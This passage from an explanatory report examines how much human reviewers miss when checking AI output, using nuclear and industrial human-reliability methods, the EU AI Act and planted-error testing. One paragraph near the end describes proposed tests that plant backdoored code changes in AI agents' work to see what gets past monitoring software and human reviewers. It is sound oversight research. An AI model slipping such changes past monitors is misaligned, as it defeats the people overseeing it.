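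This share is *r*, the proportion of catchable errors that people miss because of an aid. An analyst can therefore use any experiment with an unaided group to find the level that fits. The next table uses the unaided miss rate as *N* and compares the predictions with the observed results.

| Failure | Unaided rate | Predicted, moderate | Predicted, high | Observed with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
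| Silent events in the flight experiment | 3% | 17% | 52% | 41% |
| False alerts in the prescribing experiment | 7% | 20% | 54% | 64% |
| Missing alerts in the prescribing experiment | 49% | 56% | 75% | 78% |
| Wrong chatbot answers to puzzles | 54% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Cancers that the AI did not flag | 29% | 39% | 65% | 61% |
| Circuit-board defects that the robot did not mark | 15% | 27% | 58% | 34% |

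The value for high dependence is within about 11 percentage points of the observed rate in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the circuit boards, the observed rate falls between the values for moderate and high dependence.

HEART adjusts an HEP with a multiplier, which fits these results much less well. The aid multiplied the miss rate by nearly 14 for the silent events but by only 1.5 for the puzzles, because people who already miss half the errors can't miss 14 times as many. Of the errors people would have caught without the aid, the share they missed with it varied much less, from 22 to 61 percent. This is the best argument for using THERP's equations, although six results from five kinds of task are a small test, and the level was chosen after the results were known.

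The fit is less consistent when the analyst starts from THERP's own value of 0.1. High dependence then gives 0.55, a little below the 65 percent of wrong instructions that students followed in the flight experiment. The two fault-diagnosis experiments used nearly the same task, but one result (21 percent) matches moderate dependence and the other (75 percent) is well above high dependence. The right level evidently depends on more than the task, so an analyst who knows only the task could easily choose the wrong one.

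ASEP, Swain's simplified version of THERP, has only the zero, high and complete levels of dependence, according to Boring and Gertman. The closest miss rates an analyst could predict with it for the circuit boards are 15 percent at zero dependence and 58 percent at high dependence, while the students missed 34 percent.

### Applying the equations to a person and a machine

Swain and Guttmann designed the equations for linked human actions, such as two steps by one operator, or a step by one operator and a check by another. A model's error is not a human action, so the analyst needs a reason to think that the error and the reviewer's check are linked in a similar way.

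THERP's distinction between direct and indirect dependence is part of that reason. As Boring and Gertman explain, dependence is direct when the outcome of one task changes the chance of failure on the next, for instance by making it harder. A plausible wrong answer from the AI has this effect because it makes a reviewer who has not yet formed an opinion more likely to miss the error. Dependence is indirect when some other condition changes the relationship between the tasks. For example, operators under stress may start leaving decisions to their supervisor. A reviewer who defers to the AI only when the queue is long would be a similar case.

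Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, trace dependence between larger human failures to a mindset, meaning a wrong understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. A reviewer can take such a mindset from a model's output, although the model itself has none. Their list of causes includes misleading feedback and a wrong assessment of the situation, and both apply to a reviewer who has just read a convincing error. They add that information from any source can break the dependence if it is enough to make people correct their understanding.

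Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, also show that THERP's equations can conflict with the laws of probability. In their example, one event has a probability of 0.7 and another a probability of 0.04. Even if the second event never occurs without the first, its probability given the first is only 0.04 ÷ 0.7 = 0.057, but THERP's equation for complete dependence would make it 1.

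An analyst could run into this problem by using the wrong *N*. Suppose a model gets 20 percent of its drafts wrong, and a reviewer skims 10 percent of all drafts. Even if every skimmed draft were wrong, the reviewer would have skimmed only half of the wrong ones. High dependence with *N* = 0.1 gives 0.55, which exceeds that maximum of 0.5. The problem disappears if *N* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer would miss without the AI's influence, because that share has no such limit.

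The same definition avoids counting dependence twice. THERP's values of 0.1 and 0.2 are for people who check a colleague's work, often after seeing what the colleague did, so the values may already include some dependence. An unaided miss rate measured on similar errors doesn't include this dependence.

Herberger and Boring also point out that THERP has no equations for negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. For example, an absurd AI answer might put a reviewer on guard for the rest of the document. They propose a scale that extends in both directions from independence. For positive dependence, the high level is halfway between independence and the maximum, and the intermediate level is halfway between independence and high. If the maximum is a probability of 1, the intermediate level predicts a miss rate of 36 percent for the circuit boards, close to the observed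 34 percent.

Negative dependence might describe the screening readers whose error rate on wrongly flagged mammograms fell from 79 to 61 percent. With a minimum of 0, intermediate negative dependence gives 59 percent, which is close to the observed 61 percent, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

### SPAR-H's rule for second and later checkers

SPAR-H uses THERP's equations for dependence and adds minimum levels for a series of checkers. If a checker's failure would be the third error in the sequence, dependence must be at least moderate, and if it would be the fourth, at least high. An analyst can choose a lower level for a compelling reason but has to write the reason down.

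If the AI's error counts as the first in the sequence, the first reviewer's miss is the second, and the rule sets no minimum for it. The minimum is moderate for a second reviewer and high for a third. With *N* = 0.2 for each reviewer, the chance that all three miss an error depends heavily on how the analyst treats the first:

| Treatment | First reviewer | Second | Third | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
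| No dependence | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| SPAR-H's minimum levels | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 0.038 |
| The same, with high dependence for the first reviewer | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 0.113 |

An analyst who applies only the minimum levels would therefore leave out the reliance on the AI and underestimate the joint miss rate by a factor of three. Moderate dependence may also understate the second reviewer's miss probability, because THERP's value for a second checker is 0.5.

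Whaley and colleagues wrote their clarification because analysts were misapplying the rule. The rule applies only if the analyst models the checker as a way to recover from an error, the checker stands over the operator's shoulder, and the relationship between the two helps create the dependence. For example, they may know and trust each other, and the checker may not be using a form.

These conditions exclude a clinician who reads a finished draft. They come closer to fitting someone who watches an AI agent work and has learned to trust it. Dependence can still exist in situations the rule doesn't cover, and the analyst has to assess it separately.

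THERP and SPAR-H start from different assumptions about dependence. In THERP, an analyst must justify treating small linked steps as independent. SPAR-H deals with larger failures, and Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to justify treating those as dependent. Producing a draft and checking it are parts of one small job, so THERP's assumption suits AI review better.

### Adjusting HEART for reliance on AI

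HEART has no equations for dependence, so the analyst has to represent reliance on the AI through error-producing conditions. Suppose the analyst treats the review as a routine, highly practised task, with a nominal HEP of 0.02, and applies three conditions:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Assessed proportion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between perceived and real risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
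| Poor feedback | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.2 | 3 |

Multiplying the nominal HEP by the three effects gives 0.02 × 3.4 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.51. Each choice is easy to defend, since reviewers may think the AI is safer than it is, seldom learn which of their approvals were wrong, and are somewhat rushed. The result is close to THERP's 0.55 for high dependence.

That agreement is weak support for either figure, because small changes in the analyst's judgement move the HEART result a long way.

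| Change | Corrected HEP |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Every proportion 0.1 lower | 0.27 |
| Every proportion 0.1 higher | 0.83 |
| Every proportion halved | 0.15 |
| Risk condition left out | 0.15 |
| Feedback condition left out | 0.20 |
| Complex task (0.16) instead of the routine one | 1, reduced from 4.08 |

Analysts cannot judge a proportion to within 0.1, but changing all three proportions by that much raises the estimated share of errors the reviewer misses from about a quarter to more than four-fifths.

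An analyst has good reasons to leave out one of the conditions. The risk condition could be dropped because the students in the flight experiment did not overrate the aid. It may also overlap with the feedback condition, because reviewers who never hear about their misses will tend to underestimate the risk. Whaley and colleagues warn SPAR-H analysts against this kind of double counting and advise them to decide which influence matters most, unless each has a separate effect.

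Judging whether advice is correct resembles HEART's complex task more than its routine one. But starting from the complex task, as in the last row, gives an HEP above 1, which the analyst has to cap. The example gives a believable answer only because it starts from the routine task, which fits badly.

SPAR-H has an adjustment for results above 1, which Whaley and colleagues give as:

HEP = *N* × *M* ÷ [*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1]

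*M* is the product of all the multipliers. The formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result stays below 1. With HEART's multipliers, whose product is 25.5, it gives 0.34 for the routine task and 0.83 for the complex one. These results look more sensible, but Williams did not derive HEART's multipliers for use with this formula, so combining the two would create a new method.

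The formula is easier to justify in SPAR-H itself. A misleading display raises that method's nominal diagnosis HEP from 0.01 to 0.5. If the reviewer also has barely enough time, a further multiplier of 10 would give 5, which the formula reduces to 0.83. But SPAR-H is not independent evidence for THERP. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace its values to THERP, related sources and expert judgement. They cite THERP's table for checkers as the source for how much worse people perform without written procedures.

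### The NRC's newer methods and data

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has developed a family of methods called the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), partly because many older methods lacked a strong basis in data. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) presents the version for calculating human error probabilities. It divides a task into five kinds of mental work: detecting information, understanding it, making a decision, acting, and coordinating with other teams. The analyst estimates how likely each relevant kind is to fail under the conditions of the task.

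The supporting data are in a separate draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, which sorts them into 27 tables. Three tables give base HEPs for unfamiliar situations, incomplete or unreliable information, and complex tasks. Another 17 cover conditions that raise those HEPs, such as distraction and fatigue. Separate tables cover dependence and recovery from errors.

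The entry for bias is the closest match to a reviewer who trusts a wrong answer. Six experts from the US regulator and the nuclear industry estimated a human error probability of 0.25 for a control-room crew dismissing or discounting critical data after forming a wrong idea of the situation. A clinician who believes a draft and disregards a conflicting line in the patient's record makes much the same error.

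For a reviewer of AI output, 0.25 is probably too low. It is an expert estimate for trained crews using emergency procedures, and Xing and colleagues note that it assumes good supervision and coworkers who check one another's work. Most people who review AI drafts work alone. The draft collection also reports an error rate of 0.5 for people who are biased and short of time, based on data about dispensing medicines. Out of 50 wrong drafts, a reviewer would miss an average of 12.5 at a rate of 0.25 and 25 at a rate of 0.5.

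A wrong AI output could also count as misleading information. Xing and colleagues illustrate this factor with the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which an indicator showed a valve as closed when it was open. In their scheme, such information makes people more likely to misunderstand a situation or make a wrong decision. Applying both this factor and the bias entry at full strength would count the same effect twice, because the wrong output creates the bias.

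IDHEAS-ECA treats running out of time as a separate cause of failure. If either cause is enough for the reviewer to miss an error, and the two are independent, the combined probability is:

1 − (1 − probability of a mental error) × (1 − probability of running out of time)

If a reviewer has a mental-error probability of 0.25 and too little time for one draft in five, the probability of missing an error is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. The calculation is the same for a reviewer who approves a fifth of the outputs unread. This method accounts for a lack of time more transparently than HEART's multiplier, because an organisation can measure how often its reviewers run out of time.

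Some of the smaller adjustments are placeholders for missing data and do not show that a condition has little effect. Where studies showed that a condition harms performance but gave no usable error rates, Xing and colleagues assigned a multiplier of 1.1 or 1.2 until better data arrived. Many conditions concerning teamwork and work processes have such values. A multiplier of 1.2 would raise a miss rate of 0.1 only to 0.12, whereas high dependence raises it to 0.55.

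The draft also ranks its sources, with nuclear operations and simulators first, then operational data from other industries, laboratory experiments, expert judgement, and data not tied to a specific context, such as general error statistics. Xing and colleagues advise that data from other fields are better than none when nuclear data are missing. By this ranking, an analyst could reasonably prefer the miss rates measured in automation-bias experiments to the experts' estimate of 0.25.

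The NRC released the final collection, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025 and a companion volume, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA*, that July. The values 0.25 and 0.5 come from the draft, so an analyst should check them against both volumes before using them in an assessment.

John Stetkar, a risk consultant, criticised an early version of the calculation method in *Comments on RIL-2020-02* (2020). He noted that the general form of IDHEAS lists 68 detailed ways for people to fail, while the version for everyday use lists only five. He was concerned that this simplification could affect both the HEPs and the analysis of dependence. The simplification could matter for AI review because one reviewer may never open the source document, while another may read it and still believe the AI. An analyst with a short list could easily consider only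 one of these failures.

IDHEAS also handles dependence differently from THERP. The analyst works out how the first human failure changes the conditions for the next action, then estimates that action's HEP under those conditions. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes this method. The NRC sought public comment on the guidance in November 2025 through its *Research Information Letter Report* (2025).

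This approach adapts more naturally to a machine's error, because the analyst can ask what the reviewer sees and believes after reading a wrong draft without treating the model as a colleague. But the result is only as accurate as the HEP for those changed conditions, and for that the analyst has to return to the 0.25, with its limits.

### Recent work on supervising automation and AI

Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, looked for better data on checking and automation to update IDHEAS-ECA. They used 165 training records of licensed operators in South Korean digital control rooms and experiments on simpler simulators in the United States to calculate how often people failed to recover from errors by checking their own work or a colleague's.

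Such data could improve the estimate of *N*, because they count real failures to catch errors. They are less suitable for estimating dependence on an AI, because the errors were the operators' own and the automation performed operating tasks such as moving control rods. Park and colleagues tested whether human errors were related to the degree of automation, not how often people accept an automated system's wrong advice.

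Stein (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that automation bias in AI-assisted safety review is a problem of human and organisational reliability, and that the central issue is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors. To reduce the miss rate, the paper proposes independent verification, links from each AI finding to its evidence, and regular exercises in which staff review documents without AI. It gives no value for the miss rate, so an analyst still has to find one elsewhere.

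The evidence Stein gathers can help in choosing a dependence level. In the trial of systematically biased AI, adding explanations reduced the loss of accuracy only from 11.3 to 9.1 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume a lower level just because its AI provides explanations. Personal accountability is a better-supported reason for assuming one. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, while procedural compliance alone did not offer the same protection.

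Stein also warns that reviewers can become less careful over months or years as they learn that checking rarely finds an error. None of the corrections allows for this, so a dependence level chosen in the first month of a new system may be too low by the second year, even if the model and the reviewers stay the same.

### Choosing a correction

The most defensible correction for a reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion is to apply high dependence to the unaided miss rate, *N*. The choices of *N* and dependence level can both be checked against experiments. For work that needs professional judgement, an unaided miss rate of 0.35 gives a corrected rate of 0.675, close to the 0.7 suggested by the experiments with AI. If the aid makes reviewers miss between 22 and 61 percent of the errors they would otherwise catch, as in the six comparisons, the corrected rate is about 0.49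 to 0.75.

| Correction | Miss rate | Misses among 50 wrong outputs | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dependence, *N* = 0.35 | 0.675 | 34 | Errors that make the reviewer more careful |
| HEART, routine task with three conditions | 0.51 | 26 | The influence of the aid's answer itself |
| SPAR-H, misleading display | 0.5 | 25 | How convincing the error is |
| IDHEAS-DATA draft, bias | 0.25 | 12.5 | A reviewer who works without colleagues' checks |
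| IDHEAS-DATA draft, bias and too little time | 0.5 | 25 | How far the aid's accuracy affects trust |

High dependence also implies that even a perfect checker, with *N* = 0, would miss half of the AI's errors, which is hard to believe in full. Halving *N* from 0.2 to 0.1 would reduce the miss rate only from 0.6 to 0.55. Yet very experienced radiologists failed on wrong suggestions about 26 percentage points less often than inexperienced ones. If dependence were high for both groups, their unaided error rates would have to differ by about 51 points to produce that difference. More likely, experience also weakens dependence, so an analyst assessing experts may be able to justify a level between moderate and high.

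The assumed level of dependence should be lower when reviewers know the answer before they see the output. Clinicians who checked transcribed notes of their own conversations left errors in only about 12 percent of the faulty notes, which shows no sign of dependence. Access to a reliable source does not justify a lower level by itself, because the students in the flight experiment had accurate gauges and mostly followed the aid anyway.

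Moderate dependence is a reasonable choice when reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In four studies of this arrangement, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases. Those percentages include cases in which the advice was correct, so people must have abandoned a larger share of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Low dependence implies a loss of 5 percent, which would therefore be too optimistic. Moderate dependence implies a loss of about 14 percent and, with *N* = 0.35, gives a miss rate of 0.44.

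## Deciding how much credit a review deserves and testing it

After choosing a miss rate, the analyst works out how many errors will get past the review. Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 replies for a hospital and 2 percent are wrong, so the reviewers receive 200 errors. The review's risk reduction factor is the number of errors that enter it divided by the number that get through, which equals one divided by the miss rate.

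| Miss rate | Source of the value | Errors that get through | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | HEART, following procedures with some checking | 0.6, or about 1 | 333 |
| 0.1 | THERP, routine check with written materials | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2 | THERP, routine check without written materials | 40 | 5 |
| 0.5 | SPAR-H, misleading display | 100 | 2 |
| 0.675 | High dependence, work that needs professional judgement | 135 | 1.5 |

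A review that reduces errors by a factor of 2 prevents as many errors as switching to a model that makes half as many. A manager can therefore compare the cost of the reviewers with the cost of a better model.

The factors can mislead people about how many more errors a better review would stop. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 10 stops 115 more errors, while raising it from 10 to 333 stops only 19 more, even though that sounds like a huge improvement.

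### Adding a second reviewer

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 gives 0.01, which would mean that two reviewers let only 2 of the 200 errors through. This assumes the second reviewer is as good at catching the first one's misses as at catching errors in general.

| First reviewer's miss rate | Second reviewer's miss rate | Errors that get past both | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1, with no dependence | 2 | 100 |
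| 0.1 | 0.5, THERP's value for a second checker | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, with high dependence | 75 | 2.7 |

In the second row, the first reviewer catches 180 errors, and the second reads nearly as much but catches only 10 more. In the third row, the second reviewer catches 25 of the 100 errors the first one missed.

A different kind of checker may add more than another person with the same training. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93, because they did not all miss the same ones. Litvak did not count false alarms, which a person would have to sort through.

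### How much risk reduction an analyst may claim

In the process industries, a common limit on the credit for a human response is a factor of 10. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) quotes this limit from IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems, when discussing operators' responses to alarms. A company may claim that the operator's response reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 without complying with the standard. To claim more, it has to design the whole chain as a safety system, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses. The guidance quotes the edition available in 2012, so an analyst should check the current one.

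A factor of 10 means a failure probability of 0.1, or 20 uncaught errors in the hospital example. To claim even this much credit, the company has to document what the operator must do, show that there is enough time to do it, and make sure the operator is trained. For AI review, the equivalent would be a written list of what to check, enough time to review each draft, and training on the errors the model makes.

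An operator who hears an alarm knows that something may be wrong, but a clinician reading 10,000 drafts must find the 200 bad ones without such a signal. By analogy, an untested review should get a credit of at most 10, and most reviews deserve less.

The Energy Institute also warns against taking error probabilities straight from tables. It cites a review of British risk assessments that found several analysts had done this without justifying the values or considering local conditions. People can also reuse an estimate without its caveats. The analyst may know that 0.1 is a rough guess, but a manager who finds it in a spreadsheet two years later may take it as a measurement.

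Nuclear practice sets a similar minimum for the combined probability that several people fail. Under Kelly and Boring's screening minimum of 0.05, two reviewers would leave at least 10 of the 200 errors, the same number as with THERP's value for a second checker.

Until a review has been tested, a credit factor of about 1.5 is defensible when the reviewer sees the AI's answer first and has to judge whether it is correct. A factor of 10 is reasonable only when reviewers directly compare two items, such as a label and an order, and the organisation can show that they do so every time. Claiming a larger factor requires measurements from the review itself.

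Not every decision requires such measurements. Draft guidance for the US nuclear regulator, circulated in *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees* (Jain, 2004), asks analysts to be as realistic as necessary rather than as realistic as possible. If the hospital can tolerate 135 uncaught errors in 10,000 replies, a rough factor of 1.5 is good enough. If it can tolerate only 20, it needs to find out whether its reviewers catch enough errors to stay within that limit.

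### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law will require some organisations to address automation bias, but it sets no maximum miss rate. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must supply them in a form that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

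Explaining automation bias to reviewers is a weak safeguard on its own. The simulated flight crews who were given an explanation still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. At that rate, reviewers would miss 86 of the hospital's 200 errors.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. Separate confirmation should reduce the dependence between the two people, although both still see the match the system proposed.

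These rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in a regulation that appeared in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* lists Article 14 among the requirements with a grace period. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing gives two dates for high-risk systems:

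| High-risk systems | Date on which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, most of which were still in development in October 2026. An organisation that wants to show its oversight works therefore has to choose its own measure, and the miss rate is a good one.

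### Measuring the miss rate with planted errors

An organisation can measure its own miss rate by inserting known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they approve. Airports have done this for years. At US checkpoints, software adds fake images of guns and explosives to X-rays of real bags, and the screener has to spot them and call for a search. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, wrote on its 2009 web page *Covert Testing* that the images appear at random times of day and come from a library of tens of thousands. Screeners whose detection rate falls below a target must take extra training, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO.

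The hospital could change the waiting time in a correct draft, send the draft to a clinician in the usual way, and record whether the clinician approves it. A planted error in a letter could hurt someone, unlike an image of a fictional gun, so the software would have to hold back each altered draft after approval and restore the original text.

The number of planted errors depends on the claim that the organisation wants to support. If the true miss rate is *m*, reviewers will catch *n* errors without a miss with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below *m* with 95 percent confidence, that probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

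*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *m*)

| Miss rate to support | Planted errors needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 5 |
| Below 0.2 | 14 |
| Below 0.1 | 29 |
| Below 0.01 | 299 |
| Below 0.003 | 998 |

Even a good reviewer can easily fail a short test. Someone who misses only 5 percent of errors has about a 23 percent chance of catching all 29. The organisation could instead allow one miss in 46 planted errors, or two in 61, and still support a miss rate below 0.1. It should choose the number of planted errors in advance, because adding errors until the result looks good makes it easier for a poor review to pass.

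Many reviews will miss far more than that. If clinicians miss 20 of 30 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate is about 47 to 83 percent, which would mean missing 94 to 165 of the hospital's 200 errors. The estimate is imprecise, but it rules out THERP's 0.1 and 0.2 for that review.

These calculations assume that every planted error has the same chance of being missed, which is rarely true because some reviewers are more careful than others. If 29 clinicians each catch one planted error, the result is evidence about the group's average but only weak evidence about any individual.

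The test should also count how many correct outputs reviewers reject. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of planted errors and disagreed with 10 percent of the correct ratings. At those rates, the hospital's reviewers would catch 88 errors and send back 980 correct drafts.

Planted errors can test both the reviewer and the whole system. Suppose software flags 120 of the 200 wrong drafts, and the clinicians see only those 120 and catch 80 percent of them. The clinicians' miss rate is 0.2, but 104 of the 200 errors get through, so the system's miss rate is 0.52.

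*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this kind of end-to-end test for companies that use AI agents in their own research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all the agents' activity and count how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. The paper estimates that less than 0.01 percent of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so the reviewers' skill matters little for most of it. Outside testers have tried to get flaws past some companies' monitoring software, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

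### Why a test can make reviewers look too good

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55 percent of errors that put a rating four points off, 41 percent of those three points off and 29 percent of those two points off. A hospital that planted only large errors might measure a miss rate of 45 percent and expect 90 of its 200 errors to get through. If its real errors were mostly small, closer to 142 would get through.

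The kind of error planted also matters. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions, where the paper lacked information it should have contained. If the hospital plants only wrong doses and dates, it won't learn whether clinicians notice a missing warning. Litvak adds that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

To check for such a mismatch, the hospital could have experts carefully recheck a random sample of ordinary drafts, including approved ones. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 real errors, which is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, and finding them would take a lot of expert time. But the hospital could use them to decide what kinds of error to plant.

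Reviewers may also recognise the test. Besides projecting images, TSA sends undercover testers through checkpoints with hidden threat items. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests by local airport staff with tests by headquarters teams, using more than 15,000 results. In all three six-month periods, screeners at checkpoints had higher detection rates when local staff ran the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. A screener at another airport said staff often knew about a test because the testers kept using the same bag.

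A hospital that plants the same wrong dose in every test could give the test away. TSA's inspection office tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because word of a test spreads. A 2012 version of TSA's *Covert Testing* page describes how, over time, officers learn to spot the tests and the testers devise harder ones.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on AI reviewers of financial figures in AI drafts. The reviewers knew the error rate and checked more when it was higher. At 2 percent, the rate in the hospital example, three in four checked nothing. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but the video surveillance research suggests that people also have trouble when what they are looking for is rare.

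The hospital could limit this effect by planting one error in every 500 drafts, which would raise the total number of errors by only a tenth. It would then need 14,500 drafts to plant 29 errors and 149,500 to plant 299. For most organisations, it is therefore impractical to demonstrate a miss rate below 0.01 under normal conditions.

A result can also go out of date. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people's ability to catch a face recognition system's false matches depends on the algorithm and its security settings. A new model may likewise make errors that are fewer but harder to spot, so the hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

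Organisations can easily neglect testing when it matters most. Between 2009 and 2012, some US airports switched to new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the image-projection software, and TSA turned the tests off for an extended period. In 2013, nearly 14 percent of airports reported no results. TSA replaces images that almost everyone spots, so a year-to-year change in scores may be due to the images and not the screeners.

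### Changes that lower the miss rate

Making reviewers give reasons for their decisions can reduce the miss rate considerably. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions on it. Four had deliberate flaws, such as invented references or an irrelevant data source. The main comparison covered 129 students, about half of whom had to write a brief reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion.

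| Result | No reasons required | Written reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 20 of 65 | 10 of 64 |
| Median time for the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

If the hospital's reviewers had the same miss rates, written reasons would cut the number of uncaught errors from 130 to 82. They would add about 22 seconds per suggestion, or 61 hours for 10,000 drafts. That is roughly an hour and a quarter for each additional error caught, which is worthwhile if the errors are dangerous.

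The effect could be smaller at work. Half of the suggestions were flawed, so the students had much more reason to be critical than someone whose AI is wrong 2 percent of the time. Many of the explanations they gave were also superficial. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, the most common explanation was vague approval, such as "worth adding". A clinician with forty drafts to approve could quickly learn to type something similar.

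Having reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's has a stronger rationale, but the results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), in a summary of earlier research, describes such measures as more reliable than explanations at reducing automation bias in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three measures meant to make people think before accepting the AI's recommendation did not reduce its influence.

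If recording an answer first lowers dependence from high to moderate, the miss rate for professional judgement would fall from 0.675 to 0.44, and the hospital's uncaught errors from 135 to 88. These figures are calculated from THERP's equations, not measured in a trial. However, the clinician has to work out each reply before reading the draft, which removes much of the reason for using AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) also raises the concern that mandatory verification can make people more attached to their own initial mistakes.

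An organisation could also use the reviewer's own answer instead of asking them to judge the AI's. The experts in *EduPanel* failed to object to 56 percent of the planted errors but changed only 21 percent of their own ratings on those items, so their ratings were less vulnerable to the AI than their approval was. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly found that combining independent human and AI judgements gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice.

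Having reviewers fully verify a random sample would take less work, but there seems to be no published trial of it, and it can't prevent many errors directly. Suppose clinicians verify one draft in ten and miss 10 percent of the errors in those, while their miss rate for the rest stays at 0.675. The overall miss rate would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.675 = 0.62, which leaves about 124 errors instead of 135. The practice might make clinicians more careful with the other drafts, or it might become a ritual, another risk that *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* raises.

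Checking part of every draft may work better if the reviewer knows where to look. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers that could look up only one figure caught 32 percent of planted errors, compared with the 15 percent expected from a random choice. With nine lookups, they caught every error. Nobody has shown that people would do equally well, but a hospital could try this approach by having clinicians verify the dose or waiting time in each draft and skim the rest.

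Small changes to the software may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A hospital encourages clinicians to approve a draft if they can do so with one click but need five minutes to replace it. Returning a doubtful draft to a colleague should be nearly as easy as approving it.

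Incentives also affect how much people rely on AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made people follow the advice less and answer more accurately. This agrees with Shaw and Nave's results for pay and immediate feedback. At work, feedback is harder to provide than pay, because someone has to establish the right answer. If the hospital plants the errors, it already knows the answer and can tell the clinician immediately.

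Another approach is for the AI to give no answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), when a prediction was inaccurate, clinicians instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present. The researchers also knew which predictions were inaccurate, whereas a working system has to estimate this.

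The hospital can compare any of these changes with its current practice by randomly assigning reviewers to one or the other and planting the same errors in both groups' work. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the trial of written reasons, it would need about 67 planted errors in each group. At one planted error per 500 drafts, that would take 67,000 drafts across both groups, so a smaller organisation would have to plant errors more often or run the test for longer.
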